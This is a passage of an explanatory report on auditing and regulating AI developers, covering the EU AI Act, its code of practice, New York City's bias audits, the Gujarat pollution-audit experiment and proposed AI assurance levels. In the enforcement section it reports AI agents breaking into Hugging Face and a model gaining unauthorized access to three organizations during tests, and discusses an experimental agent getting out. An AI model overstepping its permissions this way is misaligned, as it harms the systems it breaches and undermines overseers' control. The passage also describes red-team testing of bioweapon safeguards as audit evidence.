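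The company has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. But if the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in its original file don't count as substantial. A tool that adjusts its rankings to recruiters' choices could therefore change a good deal without a new assessment.

### Harmonized standards and the postponed deadlines

The act's requirements are general. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but the act doesn't specify how many errors a hiring tool may make. Harmonized standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards organizations write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal.

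A provider that follows a harmonized standard gains a "presumption of conformity," which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may prove compliance in some other way, but then they have to convince the authorities. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption unless the EU adopts it for this purpose.

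For biometric systems, the standards also determine who does the checking. A company selling face recognition needs a notified body to assess its system unless standards exist and it applies them in full, in which case it can assess itself. Publishing the standards could therefore reduce outside checking. Supporters can reply that a precise standard leaves a company less room to be lenient with itself and makes it easier for an authority to prove a violation later. This argument is reasonable for requirements that can be tested, but less so for those that depend on judgment, such as whether a human can oversee the system properly.

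The standards organizations missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and important standards were still not ready as August 2026 approached, when the main obligations were due to apply. The Omnibus postponed those obligations. According to the law firm Cooley, they now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later. So the maker of a hiring tool doesn't have to go through the procedure yet. Even after the deadline, it can keep selling a version that was already lawfully on the market until it significantly changes the design.

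Assessors were also late, so the Omnibus gives notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices a temporary right to assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. The right lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026, and ends about half a year before the AI rules for those products take effect. In the meantime, the bodies can apply for a permanent designation. The Commission will carry out any legally required outside assessment of certain systems that it supervises itself, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

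### What notified bodies do, and how one missed a fraud

A notified body that assesses an AI system under the act's Annex VII examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can get access to the data used to train and test the system. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run its own. If every other way of checking compliance falls short, it can ask for access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate or explains its refusal. A certificate for a stand-alone system lasts up to four years, during which the notified body carries out periodic audits.

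This goes considerably further than the provider's own check, but the provider chooses and pays the notified body. The scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly such an arrangement can fail. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP's implants. Its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, had approved a design filled with medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone to save money.

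TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In that time, TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. The paperwork it reviewed described a product that met the requirements, but PIP was making a different one. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

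By then PIP was bankrupt, so patients sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that the old rules did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that it had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to decide whether patients could claim compensation, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. But in France, the highest court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favor in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent.

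The Court of Justice's ruling required notified bodies to investigate further once they had evidence of a problem. But they will not get that evidence from a competent fraudster if they announce their visits and read only what they are given.

The EU replaced those rules with a medical device regulation adopted in 2017 and applied from 2021. Notified bodies now have to audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once a year. These bodies must also arrive unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of what the factory is making. Authorities from several countries help vet the notified bodies. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover to compensate people harmed by their devices.

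The AI Act includes only part of this. A notified body "may" run extra tests during its periodic audits, but Annex VII doesn't explicitly require surprise visits or tests of the version that customers are using. A dishonest AI provider could submit one version of a model and sell another, which would be easier than hiding barrels of silicone from inspectors. The safeguards are stronger for AI inside medical devices, which follows the medical device procedure. Unlike the Illinois act, the AI Act allows fines for outside assessors that fail in their duties.

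### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the act has imposed continuing duties on the providers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, which don't go through conformity assessment. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," meaning the potential for large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes this risk when a provider trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

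A code of practice drafted by independent experts explains how companies that provide general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the act by following the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

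The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, is the part of the code that covers systemic risk, and it sets the terms for outside evaluation. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The company must give the evaluators enough computing power and time, and adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

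The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free of its control when reaching conclusions. Accenture might struggle to meet this definition if it evaluated Anthropic, because the two are business partners.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases, one of which is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already passed an assessment or that was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of dangerous and general capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model should rarely qualify.

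The other exception is more generous. It applies when a company has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. This exception is practical because qualified evaluators may not be available. But the company judges who is qualified, and could set terms that good evaluators would refuse. The main protection is that the company must justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

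Each signatory includes that justification in a report to the AI Office, along with any reports from outside evaluators that are available and not confidential. The AI Office receives the company's report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while officials in Illinois can request only a redacted audit report. The public gets less than in Illinois, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

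After release, signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These evaluators will see much less of a company than METR saw at Anthropic, but the company will have less control over what they publish.

For some incidents, the code also requires faster reports than California does. A signatory has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California normally allows 15 days.

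The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek is not on the list, and Meta publicly refused to join. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports Meta's view that the code restricts innovation and Europe is on the wrong path.

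Refusing to sign the code may give Meta a practical advantage. The act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, but its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing." Only the code firmly expects providers to use outside evaluators. Meta could therefore argue that thorough tests by its own staff satisfy the law, and the Commission would have to persuade a court otherwise.

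### The Commission's new powers and the exemption for research

Until August 2, 2026, the Commission depended on companies' cooperation. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can fine a company for refusing a request, giving a misleading answer or blocking an evaluation, even if the company's model turns out to be safe.

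There is some disagreement about whether the Commission can take a dangerous model off the market. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that it can't and that fines are its strongest tool. The act lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it doesn't comply. Scannell is right that the pressure comes from the fine, but a company that wants to stay in Europe would find the request hard to ignore.

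The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, August 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the resulting inquiries as an investigation of both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use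 of their models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal defense, because the act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Several lawyers therefore think the act does not cover the incidents.

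The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it fits an escape poorly, even though the agents reached real companies' systems. The Commission has suggested another argument, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The act's preamble gives this some support. It says that purely internal use should normally be exempt, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble can help a court interpret a law but can't override the law's articles.

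People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic both recognized that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That makes it awkward for them to argue that testing is outside the regulator's authority, but a voluntary code can't change what the act covers.

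Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, was less sure. He said the act would need updating if the exemption really was that broad, and that the Commission's plan to decide case by case didn't give companies enough legal certainty. The act's focus on the market suits products like toys, which rarely hurt anyone before they leave the factory, but an AI agent with an internet connection can do harm before it is released, as soon as it is capable enough. California avoids part of this problem by requiring frameworks to cover models that companies use internally.

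### How large the fines could be

The provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal for a company with revenue of €500 million. The following comparison with Illinois covers that company and a much larger one, treating euros and dollars as equal.

| Annual revenue | EU maximum | Illinois maximum, first violation | Illinois maximum, each later violation |
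|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 15 million (3%) | 1 million (0.2%) | 3 million (0.6%) |
| 10 billion | 300 million (3%) | 1 million (0.01%) | 3 million (0.03%) |

The maximum EU fine for the smaller company is 15 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation, and for the larger company it is 300 times. If authorities caught one violation in ten, the maximum EU fine would on average outweigh a gain of up to 1.5 million for the smaller company and 30 million for the larger, while the Illinois maximum for a first violation would outweigh a gain of up to 100,000 for either.

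These are upper limits, and the Commission has to consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted. It also has to find violations. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100. Politics may also affect enforcement, since President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

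## What required audits have achieved, and what keeps auditors honest

Illinois won't require its first audits of frontier developers until 2028, so nobody yet knows how well they will work. But New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act began requiring them for the largest online platforms that summer. Environmental regulators and stock markets have relied on private auditors for much longer, and problems have sometimes arisen when an auditor depended on the company it was checking.

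### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

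The auditor's main job is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that decides who advances to the next stage, the formula is

*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.*

Suppose a tool reads 350 résumés.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
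| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold in the "four-fifths rule," a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. A ratio below the threshold suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the result. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, since a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1.

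Auditors have a lot of freedom in how they reach these figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules mostly let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can even leave out certain periods of past data if the report discloses this.

Employers have still more freedom, because they decide whether the law applies to them. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit.

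In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that arrived by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When the researchers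 wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing business told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began looking, though nobody outside the company knows why. The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios, because the rules let auditors skip groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

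An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it, because publishing a ratio of 0.75, for example, gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under federal discrimination law. An employer that breaks the local law is fined only if the city notices, and the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation.

For the first two years, the city was unlikely to notice violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises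 Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some of which concerned the auditors' independence. All 32 had published an audit, so they were probably not the worst offenders, and employers that published nothing got even less attention.

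The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because complaints so rarely got through. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could help with null compliance, since an inspector who watches recruiters at work can judge how much weight they give a score. But the department declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

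Enforcement may now be improving. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department has a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

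The laws on frontier developers mostly avoid this weakness. Illinois bases its audit requirement on computing power and revenue, which a developer can't change by describing its internal procedures differently. An outsider who knows roughly how large a company is can tell that an audit report should exist and ask for it.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act is even clearer about who needs an audit. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. The list has about two dozen names, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. At least once a year, each has to pay for an independent audit of whether it is meeting its duties, such as explaining why it removes posts, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing "systemic risks" like harm to children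 or elections. The auditor has a right to see data, enter premises and question staff. If the audit finds problems, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It later publishes the audit report, possibly with redactions.

The first reports came out in late 2024. The auditors reached a separate conclusion on each duty, but a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Many platforms therefore failed overall even though their auditors concluded that they were meeting most of their duties. The overall opinion is a poor way to compare platforms, because a company with one narrow failing gets the same result as a company with a dozen serious ones. The individual conclusions are more informative, but some auditors withheld them for duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers got no audit conclusion on some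 of the most disputed conduct.

It is hard to tell how much effect the audits have had. The Commission's first fine under the act came from its own investigation, which it had opened almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025, the Commission ordered the social network X to pay €120 million, partly for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data.

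Critics have focused on the standards that platforms are audited against. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform has an advertising archive, but the act doesn't specify what counts as a good enough assessment of the risks to teenagers. The Commission's rules for the audits explain how to plan the work and how confident the auditor should be, but they leave much of what counts as compliance undefined. Platforms tell their auditors what benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, and an auditor without better ones may adopt them. In that case, the audit confirms that the platform met its own benchmarks, much as an Illinois audit could confirm that a developer followed a weak safety framework.

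Critics also say that auditors depend on their clients. The act prohibits fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform, and bars it from selling the platform other services related to the subject of the audit for a year before and after the audit. But the platform still chooses its auditor, and an accounting firm that audits the platform can still sell it tax advice. The market is also very small. Google alone has five services on the list, so an auditor that annoyed Google could lose a large part of its potential business.

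### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors seem bound to go easy on the clients who pay them, but this is hard to prove because outsiders seldom know what an honest audit would have found. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers were able to check pollution audits by repeating the measurements themselves.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing their certificates if they filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and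 colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer that auditors often reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. They randomly selected 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

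- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

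Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne dust, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just within it (above three-quarters of the limit). The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges' to show compliance.

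The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors still put 39% of the dust readings just within the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

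About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Readings at plants under the new system averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of this came from cleaner waste water, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the fact that the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

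The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the incentive helped. But every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central fund does little if plants can still pick a lenient one, and raising the fee does little if nobody checks the readings, because an auditor can take both the fee and a side payment.

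### What carries over to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and a handful of AI companies have little in common with hundreds of textile plants. The finding about auditors who worked under both systems probably applies best to AI. It suggests that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires the auditor and who checks the work, so there is considerable risk in a law that requires auditors to be competent and independent but lets the developer choose them.

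A low fee can also suggest that an audit is incomplete. In Gujarat, anyone who compared the price of an audit with the cost of laboratory tests could have guessed that auditors were skipping some of the tests. METR's team spent eleven weeks studying only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If an audit of a developer's entire safety framework cost less than that study, readers would have reason to wonder what the auditor had left out.

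Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for chimney dust, which a second team could measure at the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Some evidence about AI can be rechecked in a similar way. An inspector could rerun a test of dangerous knowledge on the same version of a model, or draw a new sample of transcripts. But no instrument measures whether a company's safeguards are adequate or its safety team has real authority. Two honest auditors could disagree about either, so a regulator that paid them for agreeing with each other might get conformity instead of accuracy.

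The small number of frontier AI developers is also a problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and thousands of pollution readings, enough to rank the auditors by accuracy, but frontier AI would produce only a few audits a year. Random assignment is also less useful when only two or three auditors have the necessary skills. Each developer is so rich that the promise of a job or future consulting work could be worth more to an auditor than the fee. Confidentiality is another problem, because a developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to an auditor it didn't choose.

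Lastly, plants in Gujarat had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten plants that submitted audits had their utilities cut off at least once. The Illinois law has no comparable penalty, so even truthful audits might change developers' behavior less than they changed the plants'.

### Enron, Wirecard and the audit overseer

Proposals for auditing AI most often copy financial auditing, in which the audited company still pays the auditor. Enron, an energy company, hid its debts in a network of partnerships while Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved its accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded documents about the audit, collapsed the following year.

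The Enron case is evidence against relying on reputation to keep auditors honest. Andersen had thousands of other clients and far more to lose than Enron could ever pay it. But the partners who made the decisions about Enron had careers that depended on keeping that one client happy.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then the large accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine auditors or ban them from the work. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory levy on public companies, so its inspectors don't need any company's goodwill. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of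 independent directors, which made the auditor less dependent on the managers whose figures it checks.

The inspections have found many poor audits. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the PCAOB found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better than this. But without an overseer, investors would not have these figures, and accounting firms would have less reason to improve their work.

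The basic conflict of interest remains. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, argued for making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

An overseer can also act too late. Germany had an audit regulator when Wirecard, a payments company in the country's leading share index, collapsed in June 2020. About €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Asian bank accounts almost certainly didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. For several of those years it relied on documents from a trustee instead of checking directly with the bank that supposedly held much of the money. Journalists at the *Financial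 Times* had published evidence of fraud before the collapse, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of them. The audit regulator didn't penalize EY until 2023, when it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The audit regulator's head, who had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into the company's audits, had left by then.

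EY failed to do one of the first things an auditor learns, which is to ask the bank whether an account exists. Clear standards make such failures easier to punish, but someone has to check the auditor's work early enough to prevent the loss.

### Proposed remedies for AI auditing

Reformers have suggested several ways to make AI auditors less dependent on developers. Brundage and colleagues say that new payment models urgently need to be explored. One possibility is a common fund, financed by fees from every covered developer, that would pay auditors at fixed rates. No auditor would then be paid directly by the company it was examining. The fees would have to be compulsory, because a company that could stop contributing could still put pressure on the fund. They would also have to be high enough to pay for people whom developers would like to hire.

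As the Gujarat researchers argued, however, pooled funding does little if companies can still pick a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, which might make it harder for companies to dismiss a strict auditor without explanation. Having someone else assign the auditor would address the problem more directly, and California's Assure Act would have the state assign the evaluators that the act requires.

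A public body could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest and appoint one of the rest for a fixed term that the developer couldn't cut short. This would be wiser than a lottery because there are so few auditors. Excluding everyone with a conflict would be harder than it sounds. Accenture is Anthropic's business partner, so it should probably not audit OpenAI either, since it would be judging its partner's main rival. Developers could also reasonably worry that appointments would be political, especially after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

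Cooling-off periods are easier to write into law. Sarbanes-Oxley requires members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for AI that would also cover moves in the other direction, from the company to the auditor. The bodies that oversee auditors need cooling-off periods too. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. Other KPMG staff later used leaked inspection lists to improve their paperwork before the inspectors came, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

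Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a waiting period as long as two years would leave their knowledge badly out of date. A narrower rule could let former employees start auditing at once but bar them from auditing their old employer, and perhaps require them to sell their shares in it.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Until one exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. Such a body could start with California's new register of AI auditors.

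The PCAOB can review only a fraction of company audits, but there are so few frontier AI developers that an overseer could review every audit each year and repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Such reviews are therefore the most promising addition to a law like Illinois's, under which the developer picks the auditor and nobody checks the result. Assigning auditors would do more to remove the conflict of interest, but legislators have shown less support for it, and someone would still have to catch assigned auditors who did careless work.

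The overseer would need several things that don't yet exist, including standards to judge auditors against. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that nearly all had specific standards for what auditors should examine. All gave auditors some way to get confidential information, which outside examiners of AI have struggled to obtain. The overseer would need at least as much access as the auditors, since it couldn't tell from a redacted report whether an auditor had missed something.

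A new overseer would also need political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, and the board survived only because the provision was dropped from the bill in the Senate. AI companies are richer than the accounting firms, and a new overseer would have fewer supporters than the PCAOB, which investors have relied on for more than twenty years.

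## How much confidence an audit can give

Even an honest auditor can only be as confident as the evidence allows. One audit of a frontier developer might involve three weeks of querying a single model, while another might involve several years of access to every system the company runs. The company could call itself "audited" after either one, whether the audit was voluntary or required by law. Researchers also use the word differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reserves "audit" mainly for checks on a finished system's results and uses "assurance" for reviews that also cover how people built it, while Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both.

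Accountants reduce this confusion by stating how sure they are, usually as "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

### The four levels

| Level | Scope | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system and the decisions about it | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; selected documents; a few interviews | Most of what the company says | A short test found no serious problem |
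| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; safety documents; incident records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
| AAL-3 (high) | All the company's activities | Several years | Everything relevant, including model weights, training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No major training run or product has escaped examination |
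| AAL-4 (very high) | All the company's activities, assuming that it may cheat | Continuous | The same, plus tests of the hardware and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way around the checks | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to evade the rules |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and negligence, but they are unlikely to uncover fraud. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 should work even against a company with plenty of money and a strong motive to cheat. A company audited at a high level may still be unsafe, since the auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are very poor.

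Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 feasible and counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but a far narrower scope.

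They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment came promptly, but they were very uncertain about both dates.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be defined as those that have produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best. They expect some future systems to need the highest levels but don't say which systems. AAL-4 borrows from arms control because the United States and China might one day want to verify each other's promises about AI, and neither would have much trust in the other.

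### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop users from getting meaningful help with making a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, the auditor might send the model 300 dangerous requests, some of them disguised. Suppose the model answers most of them with the safety filters off and none with the filters on. This is good evidence that the filters do something, but they could still fail more often than one might expect. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. That is about 5% when *p* is 1%, so the auditor can't confidently rule out a success rate just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, someone who made 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker's attempts might also be better than the auditor's, and the auditor has only the company's word that customers get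 the same filters.

An AAL-2 auditor would have months to attack the safeguards and could remove all of them to see what each contributes. The auditor could also repeat a sample of the company's tests, which might reveal that the company had reported only its best results. Incident records and interviews would help show whether the filters had failed before and who could switch them off. The auditor would also check that the tested model was the one customers use by comparing statistical patterns in the models' output.

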